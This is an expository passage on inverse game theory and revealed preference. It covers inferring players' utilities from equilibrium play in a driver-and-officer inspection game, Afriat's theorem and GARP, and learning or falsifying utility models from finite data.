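# Inferring Utilities from Observed Play: Inverse Game Theory, Revealed Preference and the Limits of Fixed Data

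## From utilities to behaviour and back

Inverse game theory is the study of how to infer what the players of a game want from the way they play it. The older, related field of revealed preference theory mostly studies how to infer a single buyer's tastes from purchases. In both fields the unknown is a *utility*, a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. Many writers call this a *payoff*. The players can be people, firms or computer programs.

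Most of game theory addresses the forward question of how agents will act, given their utilities. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) poses the inverse question of whether an observer who sees only how agents act can infer what they want. Answering it requires some tools from the forward direction.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

A *normal-form game* consists of a finite set of players and, for each player, a finite set of actions and a utility function. The utility function $u_i$ of player $i$ gives a number for every combination of the players' actions, so it depends on the others' actions as well as $i$'s own. All players choose at the same time.

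A driver chooses Speed or Obey, and a police officer chooses Check or Rest. In each cell below, the driver's utility comes first and the officer's second.

| | Check | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | −4, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Obey** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The driver gets 0 from obeying, whether the officer rests or checks. Speeding gives the driver 1 if the officer rests and −4 if the officer checks. The officer gets 0 from resting, 3 from checking a speeding driver and −1 from checking an obedient one.

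No pair of definite actions is stable in this game. If the driver speeds, the officer prefers to check, but then the driver prefers to obey. If the driver obeys, the officer prefers not to spend effort on checking, but then the driver prefers to speed. A pair of *mixed strategies* can be stable, however. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its *support* is the set of actions that the player chooses with positive probability. A player's *best response* is any strategy that gives the player the highest expected utility against the strategies of the others.

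A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independently chosen strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, used a fixed-point theorem to show that every finite game has at least one. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, derived a condition that is more useful for finding one by hand: in equilibrium, a player uses an action only if no other action would do better against the others' strategies. A player who mixes two actions must therefore be indifferent between them.

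That is enough to solve the game. Let $q$ be the probability that the officer checks. The driver expects

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-4) = 1-5q$$

from Speed and 0 from Obey, and is indifferent only when $q = 1/5$. Let $p$ be the probability that the driver speeds. The officer expects

$$3p - (1-p) = 4p-1$$

from Check and 0 from Rest, and is indifferent only when $p = 1/4$. So the driver speeds a quarter of the time and the officer checks a fifth of the time. There is no other equilibrium, because as soon as either player settles on one action the cycle above starts again.

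The driver's utilities, 1 and −4, appear only in the equation that determines how often the officer checks, and the officer's utilities, 3 and −1, appear only in the equation that determines how often the driver speeds. This is because each player's mix has to keep the *other* player indifferent, so the other player's utilities determine it. Suppose a legislature raises the fine, and a speeder who meets a check now gets −9 instead of −4. The driver's indifference equation becomes $1-10q = 0$, so the officer checks half as often as before, and the driver still speeds a quarter of the time.

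Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, made this argument about penalties in general: in a game with no equilibrium in definite actions, a larger penalty changes the frequency of enforcement but not the frequency of crime. He called the mistake of treating a rational opponent as if it were the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". The claim drew several replies, and Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that his broader case against using decision theory where game theory belongs had survived them. The specific prediction rests on the substantial assumption that both players reach the new mixed equilibrium after the fine goes up. It also fails if the fine is so small that the driver prefers to speed even when checked, since the driver then always speeds. If play is in equilibrium, the driver's speeding rate is evidence about the officer's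 utilities, so an analyst who wants to infer the driver's utilities has to look at how often the officer checks.

Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently. A *correlated equilibrium* drops that requirement. It is a joint distribution of recommended actions that every player is willing to follow, given the recommendation received; a traffic light that shows green to one road and red to the other is the standard picture. Formally, for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

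$$\sum_{a_{-i}} P(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\bigr]\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$ and $P$ is the joint distribution. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

Correlation can change which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) used the game of "chicken". If both players yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both stand firm, they get nothing. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own part. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to be yielding or standing firm, so obeying gives 4 on average and disobeying gives 3.5. A player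 told to stand firm knows that the other will yield, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. Both players average 5, a pair of payoffs that no Nash equilibrium of the game gives, nor any lottery over its Nash equilibria.

In the driver and officer game a mediator achieves nothing. Writing S, O, C and R for the four actions, the four inequalities link up as

$$P_{SR}\ \ge\ 4P_{SC}\ \ge\ \tfrac{4}{3}P_{OC}\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{3}P_{OR}\ \ge\ P_{SR}.$$

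The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same number, so each inequality holds with equality, and the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium already found.

### Rationalising, identifying and predicting

The inverse problem is to infer the table's missing utilities from the frequencies, 1/4 and 1/5. "Inferring the utilities" can mean several things, and a method that is good at one may be useless for another.

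To *rationalise* behaviour is to find some utilities under which it is optimal or in equilibrium. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) recommend that experimenters check a model by finding out whether it admits any utilities that fit the data. This check can be far too easy to pass. If a driver gets 0 from every outcome, every strategy is a best response, including speeding a quarter of the time. Partly for this reason, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, call the inference problem "fundamentally ill-posed". They also worry that once an analyst rules out such empty solutions, no utilities may fit, because real agents make mistakes and models of their surroundings are only approximate.

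*Identifying* utilities means narrowing those that fit the observed behaviour to a single answer, apart from differences that can never affect behaviour. Anyone who wants to know why the players act as they do needs this. In a longer version of their paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) describe it as the typical interest of econometricians, who take the observed behaviour as the truth and want to know the intentions behind it. Their examples include a study by Nevo that found evidence against price-fixing among makers of breakfast cereal. They say machine learning researchers care most about whether the fitted model *predicts* what the players will do.

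Predicting behaviour can require less than full identification of the utilities, but a rationalisation that fits the data perfectly may still be useless for predicting play in a new game. To forecast next month's speeding on the same road, the analyst can report last month's rate without knowing any utilities. Utilities become useful when the game changes. Suppose everyone learns that the officer is on leave. The driver in the table, whose utilities are 1 and −4, will speed every day. A driver with utilities of 2 and −8 would do the same, so the analyst does not need to know which of the two is on the road. But a driver who gets 0 from every outcome fits the original data equally well, and the model makes no prediction about what that driver will do.

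### Differences that never affect play

Even the most ambitious inference has a limit that comes from the definition of a best response. Two games with the same players and actions are *strategically equivalent* if each player's utilities differ only by a term that does not depend on that player's own action:

$$v_i(a) = u_i(a) + h_i(a_{-i}).$$

Here $a$ is the combination of all players' actions, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are player $i$'s utilities in the two games, and $h_i$ depends only on the other players' actions.

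A second driver might feel the same way about speeding and fines but hate the sight of a patrol, and so lose 10 whenever the officer checks, whether or not the driver is speeding. This driver gets −14 from Speed and −10 from Obey when the officer checks, and still gets 1 and 0 when the officer rests. The difference between Speed and Obey is still −4 when the officer checks and 1 when the officer rests. The extra loss cancels out of every comparison the driver makes, for any belief about the officer, so both drivers have the same best responses. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, state more generally that strategically equivalent games share all their best responses and therefore all their Nash equilibria. The correlated equilibrium condition above also contains only payoff differences, so the games have the same correlated equilibria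 too.

More data of the same kind cannot help, because the two drivers would always generate identical data. Dropping the assumption that players are in equilibrium does not help either. Zhang and colleagues study *no-regret learners*, players whose average shortfall against the best single action in hindsight goes to zero, and point out that their regret also depends only on utility differences. They conclude that an observer can learn a game only up to strategic equivalence, and they aim for that.

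The argument depends on each player taking the others' actions as given. A driver who could bribe the officer to rest, or who thought that speeding today would bring more checks tomorrow, would have a reason to act on the dislike of patrols, and the two drivers would behave differently. But they would then be playing a different game, with actions or consequences that the two-by-two table leaves out. Play in the original game also doesn't reveal the scale of a player's utilities, because doubling all the numbers leaves play unchanged. An outsider who offers the driver money to obey could find out how large the stakes are relative to the payment.

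Zhang and colleagues regard learning a game up to strategic equivalence as sufficient for most practical purposes. That seems right for predicting or steering play, but judging whether the players are well off plainly requires the missing term. In equilibrium the first driver averages 0 and the second −2, although they behave identically. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits any game into parts, one of which, the nonstrategic component, consists of exactly these missing terms. Changing this component alone can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, those in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Hargreaves Heap and Seven obtain a similar result for cautious players, who choose whatever has the best worst case. For any Nash equilibrium, there is a strategically equivalent game in which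 the equilibrium keeps its payoffs and two cautious players would both do at least as well as they would in equilibrium. An analyst who saw only equilibrium play could not rule that game out.

### Two lines of work and two complaints

The economist Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory in 1938 with a paper on consumer behaviour, in which he remarked that even the most modern analysis of demand still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that from about the middle of that year Samuelson advocated ordinal utility, which ranks outcomes without measuring them, and disputes the reading of him as a behaviourist who wanted utility out of economics altogether. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, warns against treating what followed as one theory, since the name covers a broad programme with sharply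 different versions. The version closest to inverse game theory concerns whether any utility function fits a list of purchases at known prices, a question that Afriat's theorem of 1967 settles for finite lists. Much later, in 2011, Waugh and colleagues posed what they called the inverse equilibrium problem for games, aiming to predict play and carry the predictions over to new games. Kuleshov and Schrijvers followed economists in describing the unknown utilities by linear inequalities, and showed that for many large games with a compact description a computer can efficiently find utilities that fit a given equilibrium.

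Zhang and colleagues make two complaints about this body of work. The first is that it often assumes the observed behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, which they call "arguably unrealistic", especially because such equilibria are hard to compute. Finding one is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast method. This is barely a problem in the driver and officer game, where two lines of algebra were enough, but in large games it may be unreasonable to suppose that the players have found an equilibrium that a computer could not. Aumann had earlier raised a doubt that applies to small games too. A player has reason to play their part of an equilibrium only if they expect the others to play theirs, and the others are in the same position, so the justification is circular.

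The other complaint concerns *fixed* or *passive* data, observations that the analyst receives and cannot influence. Such data, they write, often lead to "trivial impossibility results", trivial in the sense that the proofs are short. If two different sets of utilities produce exactly the same observations, any method of inference must return the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. For example, the driver in the table and the driver who cares about nothing can both speed a quarter of the time while the officer checks a fifth of the time. A faster computer could not tell them apart, and ten more years of watching the same road would only measure the same two frequencies more precisely.

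Answering one of these two complaints tends to make the other worse. A weaker assumption about how the players behave is easier to believe but excludes fewer utilities. An analyst who replaces Nash equilibrium with a weaker assumption and keeps the same data will therefore generally know less about what the players want, and never more.

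## What a buyer's choices reveal

A buyer who faces posted prices is the simplest case of the inverse problem. Nobody else's strategy affects what the buyer gets, so the analyst can drop the equilibrium assumption and suppose only that the buyer takes the best thing they can afford. For each of $T$ purchases, the analyst sees the price vector $p^t$ and the *bundle* $x^t$ that the buyer took, meaning a quantity of each good. At those prices, a bundle $x$ costs $p^t\cdot x$, the sum of price times quantity.

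### Purchases that contradict each other

Suppose that on the day the buyer chose $x^t$, another bundle $y$ cost no more. The buyer could have bought $y$ instead, so $x^t$ must be at least as good, and economists say that $x^t$ is *directly revealed preferred* to $y$. If $y$ was strictly cheaper and the buyer always wants more, $x^t$ must be strictly better, because the buyer could have bought $y$ and spent the change on more goods.

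A buyer chooses quantities of two goods, bread and cheese. At prices (1, 2), the buyer takes the bundle (1, 2), one unit of bread and two of cheese, and spends 5. At prices (2, 1), the same buyer takes (2, 1) and again spends 5. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 4, so if utility increases with the quantities, the chosen bundle must be strictly better. No such utility can explain both choices, because each bundle would have to be strictly better than the other.

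The utility function has to increase with the quantities because a buyer who values every bundle equally, like the driver who gets 0 from every outcome, fits any data. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note that utility maximisation has no testable implications until the analyst excludes such cases, usually by assuming that more is better.

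Samuelson's original axiom of 1938 rules out direct reversals between two bundles, like the one above. Contradictions can also run through a longer chain. Suppose a buyer has 2 to spend each day and takes a single piece of fruit:

| | Apple | Banana | Coconut | Buyer takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Day 1** | 2 | 1 | 3 | Apple |
| **Day 2** | 3 | 2 | 1 | Banana |
| **Day 3** | 1 | 3 | 2 | Coconut |

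In these purchases, the buyer prefers the apple to the banana, the banana to the coconut and the coconut to the apple. No two of the purchases contradict each other, but all three together are inconsistent. The first two make the apple *indirectly revealed preferred* to the coconut, and the third contradicts this.

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, excludes cycles of any length. Write $x^t\,R\,x^s$ if $x^s$ cost no more than $x^t$ when the buyer took $x^t$, and $x^t\,P\,x^s$ if it cost strictly less. GARP requires that there be no sequence of observations with

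$$x^{t_1}\,R\,x^{t_2}\,R\,\cdots\,R\,x^{t_K}\quad\text{and}\quad x^{t_K}\,P\,x^{t_1}.$$

Any buyer who maximises an increasing utility satisfies this, since otherwise the utility of $x^{t_1}$ would have to exceed itself.

### Afriat's theorem

It is much less obvious that GARP is enough. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1967, showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. In its modern form, Afriat's theorem states that a finite list satisfies GARP if and only if there are numbers $u^t$ and strictly positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that

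$$u^s\ \le\ u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)\qquad\text{for all } s,t.$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of the bundle $x^t$, and $\lambda^t$ is roughly what one more unit of money would have been worth to the buyer that day. These *Afriat inequalities* are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can check them quickly by linear programming. For the buyer of bread and cheese, they are $u^2\le u^1-\lambda^1$ and $u^1\le u^2-\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $\lambda^1+\lambda^2\le 0$, which is impossible when both multipliers are positive.

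When the inequalities do have a solution, the utility function is

$$U(x)=\min_t\ \bigl[u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\bigr].$$

The function $U$ fits the buyer's choices. If the buyer could have afforded a bundle $x$ at observation $t$, then $p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\le 0$, so the $t$-th term in the minimum is at most $u^t$, and so is $U(x)$. The inequalities guarantee that $U(x^t)$ is exactly $u^t$, so no affordable bundle had higher utility than the one the buyer chose.

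*Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) works through an example with three purchases. Each row below gives the prices on one day, the bundle the buyer chose and what each of the three bundles would have cost at those prices.

| Prices | Buyer takes | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (2, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
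| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | 5 |

On the first day the buyer could have afforded either of the other bundles, on the second day only (2, 1) besides the one taken, and on the third day neither alternative. There is no cycle. Polisson and Renou rank the bundles (4, 1), (2, 2), (2, 1) from best to worst, and give the worst a utility of 0. The next gets 1/2 and the best gets 3/4, so the second step up the ranking adds half as much as the first. The multipliers 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, in the order of the table, then satisfy all the inequalities. Writing $b$ for bread and $c$ for cheese, the utility function simplifies to

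$$U(b,c)=\min\left\{\frac{b+2c}{8},\ \frac{b+c-3}{2},\ \frac{2b+c-5}{2}\right\}.$$

This function is *concave*, meaning that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. Afriat's construction always produces a concave function, so if any increasing utility fits a finite list of purchases, a concave one does too. Concavity here comes from the analyst's construction, not from evidence about the buyer. Polisson and Renou trace it to the freedom to choose the utility scale. Purchases reveal at most a ranking, so the analyst can shrink the steps between higher-ranked bundles until the function is concave. A buyer who dislikes mixtures will not choose them at posted prices, so the purchases never show how bad the mixtures would have been. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness". In theories that fix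 the utility scale except for its unit and zero point, as expected utility does for choices between gambles, concavity is a restriction that data can contradict.

GARP also gives only a yes or no answer, so one small mistake in a hundred purchases can make a buyer fail. Afriat proposed a softer version in 1973, which counts an alternative as rejected only if it cost less than some fraction of what the buyer spent. The buyer who took (1, 2) and then (2, 1) spent 5 each time, and the rejected bundle cost 4. The contradiction disappears once the fraction is lowered to 0.8, so the purchases fit a buyer willing to waste a fifth of the budget.

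### Purchases that could not have failed

Now keep the prices fixed at $p$ and let only the buyer's income change. A buyer who spends the whole income $m_t$ chooses a bundle with $p\cdot x^t=m_t$. One bundle is then revealed preferred to another exactly when the buyer had at least as much income on the day of the first purchase. A cycle would require

$$m_{t_1}\ge m_{t_2}\ge\cdots\ge m_{t_K}>m_{t_1},$$

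which is impossible. The budgets sit inside one another, and every list of choices that exhausts them passes. A buyer could spend everything on bread with an income of 10, everything on cheese with 11 and everything on bread again with 12. The utility $U(x)=p\cdot x$ fits all of this, since it makes the buyer indifferent between all the ways of spending a given income. At most, the data can test whether the buyer spends the whole budget.

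Passing the test is informative only if the buyer could have failed it. In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) therefore use Selten's measure of predictive success. The score is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, minus the share of all possible choices that would have passed. With fixed prices every choice would pass, so the score is $1-1=0$.

Two budgets that cross aren't very demanding either. With the earlier prices of (1, 2) and (2, 1), and 5 to spend each time, the choices on the first budget line that would also have been affordable on the second day are those with less than 5/3 units of bread, a third of the line. The same holds for cheese on the second line. The two purchases contradict each other only if both fall in these thirds, so a buyer who picked a point on each line at random would fail one time in nine. A pass therefore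 scores only $1-8/9=1/9$. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to panel data (repeated observations of the same consumers) and found that it can radically change the assessment of how well the theory performs. A reported pass rate seems nearly meaningless without some figure of this kind.

### From fitting to forecasting

Even in data that could have failed, many different utilities usually remain. In Polisson and Renou's example, (4, 1) and (2, 2) cost the same on the day the buyer took (4, 1), so the buyer may have been indifferent between them. Giving both a utility of 1/2, with multipliers 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, also solves the Afriat inequalities, and the utility becomes

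$$V(b,c)=\min\left\{\frac{b+2c-4}{4},\ \frac{b+c-3}{2},\ \frac{2b+c-5}{2}\right\}.$$

Both $U$ and $V$ fit all three purchases perfectly. Suppose prices change to (2, 3) and the buyer has 10 to spend. The best bundle is 3.2 units of bread and 1.2 of cheese under $U$, but two units of each under $V$.

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test purchases, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. Such a forecast is generally a range. Here, any bundle on the new budget line with less than 2 units of bread would have been cheaper than (2, 2) on the day the buyer chose (2, 2). The buyer can still afford (2, 2), so choosing such a bundle now would violate GARP. Every other point on the line is consistent with the data, so the forecast is a rather wide range, between 2 and 5 units of bread.

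In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, first presented in 2012, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018) study how many purchases a learner must observe to make good forecasts. Each day an unknown probability distribution generates prices and a budget, and the buyer takes the best affordable bundle. After $m$ days the learner must output a utility function. For a chosen error rate $\delta$, the learner succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the observed days, the function picks a bundle as good as the buyer's own choice on at least a $1-\delta$ fraction of future days. Future days come from the same distribution, so the learner doesn't have to forecast purchases at prices that never occur.

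Beigman and Vohra posed the problem this way in 2006. Their main result uses the *fat-shattering dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. Suppose each function turns a budget into a quantity of bread. Given some budgets, a threshold quantity for each and a margin, the class *shatters* these budgets if, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class is on the required side of each threshold by at least the margin. The fat-shattering dimension at that margin is the largest number of budgets the class can shatter. If it is infinite, there are arbitrarily large sets of budgets for which the buyer's choices on some imply nothing about the rest.

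The fixed-price example shows how this can happen. Let bread and cheese both cost 1, and let income vary between 1 and 2. For any finite set of incomes, the buyer can spend everything on bread or everything on cheese at each one, and every such pattern satisfies GARP. Because the incomes differ, every pattern also satisfies a stricter axiom. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that when this axiom holds, some well-behaved utility makes each choice the unique best one. If the threshold is half the income, every choice clears it by at least 1/2, so increasing utilities can shatter any number of budgets. Suppose a coin toss determines the buyer's choice at each of a million equally likely incomes. A forecaster who has seen a thousand purchases knows the choice at no more than a thousandth of the incomes and can only guess the rest.

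According to Zadimoghaddam and Roth, Beigman and Vohra showed that the dimension is infinite for the class of all monotone utilities, so no algorithm, however slow, can use a finite sample to give a non-trivial predictive guarantee that holds for every distribution. Requiring concavity doesn't help, because Afriat's theorem supplies a concave utility for any purchases that an increasing utility fits. Beigman and Vohra's result rules out only guarantees that assume nothing about the distribution. If only three combinations of prices and income ever occur, for example, a forecaster can memorise three purchases.

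Afriat's function is poorly suited to forecasting because it can have as many linear pieces as there are purchases, so it grows with the data instead of summarising them. Zadimoghaddam and Roth warn that such functions tend to overfit. In response to a result of Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, they add that a fitted utility that is easy to maximise cannot predict the choices of a buyer whose true utility is intractable to maximise.

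Beigman and Vohra also showed that if the buyer's utility satisfies a *bounded-jump* condition, the fat-shattering dimension is finite and a finite sample is enough. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, state the positive result for demand that is *income-Lipschitz*, which means that a small change in income can change the purchase by at most a fixed multiple $L$ of that change. This excludes the buyer who switches from all bread to all cheese when income rises by a penny. For a given $L$, the number of observations the learner needs grows only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed average squared error in the predicted quantities and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of exceeding it.

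The condition is plausible for a household's weekly groceries but much less so for large indivisible purchases, where a small rise in income can lead someone to buy a car. It also has to be assumed, since a finite list of purchases can't rule out a jump in demand between two observed incomes. Where it holds, it is useful for more than forecasting. Gauthier and colleagues use it to test whether a buyer belongs to a narrower class, such as those whose preferences among foods don't depend on their purchases of clothes. They fit a demand function, bound its distance from the true one, and reject the class if the fitted function is further from the class than that bound allows. This test has a small probability of wrongly rejecting the class, which an exact test on the data would not have.

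### Learning simple utilities

Another way to restore learning is to assume that the utility has a simple form. Zadimoghaddam and Roth start with linear utilities, $v\cdot x$, where $v_i$ is the value of a unit of good $i$ and the buyer can take at most one unit of each of $n$ goods. Such a buyer ranks the goods by value per unit of money, $v_i/p_i$, and buys them in that order until the money runs out. At most one good ends up partly bought. If the buyer takes more of good $i$ than of good $j$, then good $i$ must offer at least as much value for money, so

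$$\frac{v_i}{v_j}\ \ge\ \frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on $v_i/v_j$ for every pair of goods, starting from 0 and infinity. Whenever the buyer takes more of $i$ than of $j$, it raises the lower bound to $p_i/p_j$ if that is higher. Whenever the buyer takes more of $j$, it lowers the upper bound to $p_i/p_j$ if that is lower. To forecast a purchase, it picks any values whose ratios lie within all the bounds and computes the best bundle under those values.

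For example, suppose bread and cheese both cost 1 and a buyer with little money takes only bread. Then bread is worth at least as much to the buyer as cheese. If bread later costs 2 and cheese still costs 1, and the buyer takes only cheese, then bread is worth at most twice as much as cheese. So the ratio of their values is between 1 and 2. That is enough to predict that the buyer will take bread first when bread costs 0.8 times as much as cheese, and cheese first when bread costs 2.5 times as much. When bread costs 1.4 times as much, the algorithm might be wrong.

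The proof bounds how often this happens. For each pair of goods, consider the range of price ratios just below the true value ratio that is wide enough to catch an informative purchase (one with more of $i$ than of $j$) with probability $\delta/n^2$. A single such purchase moves the lower bound into this range. The probability that none of $m$ purchases does so is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\delta}{n^2}\right)^m\ \le\ e^{-m\delta/n^2},$$

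and this equals $\delta/n^2$ when

$$m=\frac{n^2}{\delta}\ln\frac{n^2}{\delta}.$$

The same argument works for the upper bound. The failure probabilities over all pairs sum to at most $\delta$, and the remaining gaps between the bounds cause a wrong forecast with probability at most $\delta$. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of $n^2\ln(n^2/\delta)/\delta$ observations. With an error rate of 5%, the formula gives about 15,000 purchases for ten goods and about 72,000 for twenty. The learner never finds the exact values, but it doesn't need them to forecast well, because the price ratios that fall in the remaining gaps rarely occur.

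Zadimoghaddam and Roth extend the method to utilities that add up a separate concave function for each good, by cutting each good into small slices and comparing the values of slices of different goods. They left open how many observations the linear case requires. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, answered this with a rate of order $d/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of goods and $\epsilon$ the error rate. No method can improve on this rate. It is better than the earlier one by a factor of $d$, so doubling the number of goods roughly doubles the data requirement instead of quadrupling it. Their method treats each possible bundle as a label to predict, and looks for the smallest weights under which every purchase beats all the affordable alternatives by a fixed margin. This is a support vector machine,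 a standard machine learning technique that a computer can carry out efficiently.

The same framework covers other simple utilities. Balcan and colleagues get a rate of order $d/\epsilon$ for utilities with a constant elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one good replaces another), provided the learner already knows the elasticity. The easiest case is a buyer who needs goods in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. One purchase is then enough to reveal the recipe, if the buyer takes the cheapest of the equally good bundles and so never buys a surplus of any ingredient. (A learner who can set the prices can do more, and determine the utility exactly.)

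All these guarantees depend on the assumed form of the utility function being right, or nearly right. A buyer with a linear utility always buys as much as possible of the best-value good before buying any of the next, and few shoppers behave like that. Balcan and colleagues allow a small fraction of purchases to deviate from the linear model, but that doesn't cover a buyer who regularly buys some of everything.

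### Theories that data can refute

The flexibility that makes a theory hard to learn also makes it hard to refute. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) illustrates this with Alice, a theorist who wants her theory to succeed, and Bob, a sceptical journal editor. Alice asks a subject to choose between two options in each of $k$ questions. She can't tamper with the answers, but she picks the questions, and Bob worries that she has chosen questions for which her theory could explain any pattern of answers. The theory's *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* is the largest $k$ for which such a questionnaire exists. (It is the yes-or-no counterpart of the fat-shattering dimension.) With more questions than that, at least one pattern of answers would refute the theory.

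Basu and Echenique study choices between bets that pay different amounts in different *states of the world*, such as the possible winners of an election. They compare three theories for a subject who cares only about amounts of money and isn't averse to risk as such:

| Theory | How the subject values a bet | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | By its average payment, given one set of probabilities for the states | Linear in the number of states |
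| Choquet expected utility | By a kind of average in which the weights need not add up like probabilities | Exponential in the number of states |
| Max-min expected utility | By its worst average payment over several sets of probabilities | Infinite with three or more states |

For expected utility with ten states, eleven questions are enough to rule out a rigged questionnaire. Choquet expected utility requires more than 250 questions with ten states and more than 180,000 with twenty. For max-min expected utility with at least three states, no number of questions is enough. Economists developed the two more flexible theories because people often prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, in ways that no single set of probabilities can explain.

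The max-min result has a geometric explanation. With three states, the possible probabilities form a triangle. The subject's sets of probabilities make up a region inside it, whose boundary can have any number of sides. Alice draws a disc in the triangle and marks many small, separate slivers along its edge. For each sliver, she finds a bet whose average payment falls below some fixed sum exactly when the probabilities lie in that sliver, and asks the subject to choose between the bet and the sum. If the subject takes the bet, Alice cuts the sliver off the region, and otherwise she leaves it on. Since the slivers don't overlap, any list of answers fits some region. With only two states, the region is an interval with only two ends to adjust, and the theory becomes learnable.

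Max-min expected utility can be refuted despite its infinite VC dimension. A subject who prefers a sure 1 to a sure 2 contradicts it with a single answer, just as two purchases at crossing budgets can violate GARP even though a million purchases at fixed prices can't. But sample size alone can't reassure Bob. The infinite dimension also implies that no number of choices is enough to learn max-min preferences without further restrictions, whereas a fairly small sample is enough to learn expected utility. Basu and Echenique conclude that an analyst who wants to use the max-min theory has to restrict the allowed sets of probabilities, or else control the subject's options or know precisely how they arise.

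## The utilities that fit an observed equilibrium

A buyer's purchases are informative because prices change, so each day can bring a new comparison. In a game, the other players' strategies take the place of prices. These strategies don't change while the players stay in one equilibrium, so each player keeps responding to the same strategies however long the analyst watches.

### Conditions on the payoff table

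Let $x$ be the row player's mixed strategy and $y$ the column player's. Let $A$ be the table of the row player's utilities, so that the row player gets $A_{ij}$ from action $i$ when the column player chooses action $j$. The analyst knows $x$ and $y$ and wants to infer $A$. Against $y$, action $i$ has an expected utility of

$$(Ay)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,y_j.$$

The row player's overall expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by $x$. An average can equal the highest of its numbers only if all the weight is on numbers that are equally high. So $x$ is a best response to $y$ exactly when there is some number $v$ with

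$$(Ay)_i=v\ \text{ if } x_i>0,\qquad (Ay)_i\le v\ \text{ if } x_i=0.$$

Every action in the row player's support has the same expected utility, and no action outside it has more. Nash derived this condition in 1951. Someone computing an equilibrium knows $A$ and has to find $x$ and $y$, including their supports. An analyst who already knows $x$ and $y$ also knows the supports, so the condition becomes a list of equations and inequalities that are linear in the entries of $A$. The column player's utilities satisfy a similar list, with $x$ in place of $y$. The two lists share no unknowns, so the analyst can treat the players separately.

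The row player's own strategy enters these conditions only through its support. It matters whether the driver sometimes speeds, but the exact rate of speeding carries no information about the driver's utilities. The same fact underlies Tsebelis's point that the penalty for speeding doesn't affect the equilibrium rate of speeding. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls this a paradox and notes that the gain from crime doesn't affect the equilibrium crime rate either.

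A table with 0 in every cell satisfies all the conditions, whatever $x$ and $y$ are. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that this holds in every game, not just for the driver who gets 0 from every outcome. Analysts usually exclude the zero table with a normalisation or a rule for choosing among the utilities that fit, but many other tables remain. If $A$ fits, so does any positive multiple of it, and the sum of two tables that fit also fits. If the row player uses every action, the conditions are all equations, so $-A$ fits too, because a player with exactly the opposite preferences is indifferent between the same actions.

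### Inverting the driver and officer game

In the driver and officer game, the driver speeds a quarter of the time and the officer checks a fifth of the time. Let $r$ be the driver's gain from speeding instead of obeying when the officer rests, and $c$ the gain when the officer checks. In the true game $r=1$ and $c=-4$, but the analyst doesn't know this. Since the driver uses both actions, they must have the same expected utility:

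$$\tfrac45\,r+\tfrac15\,c=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=-4r.$$

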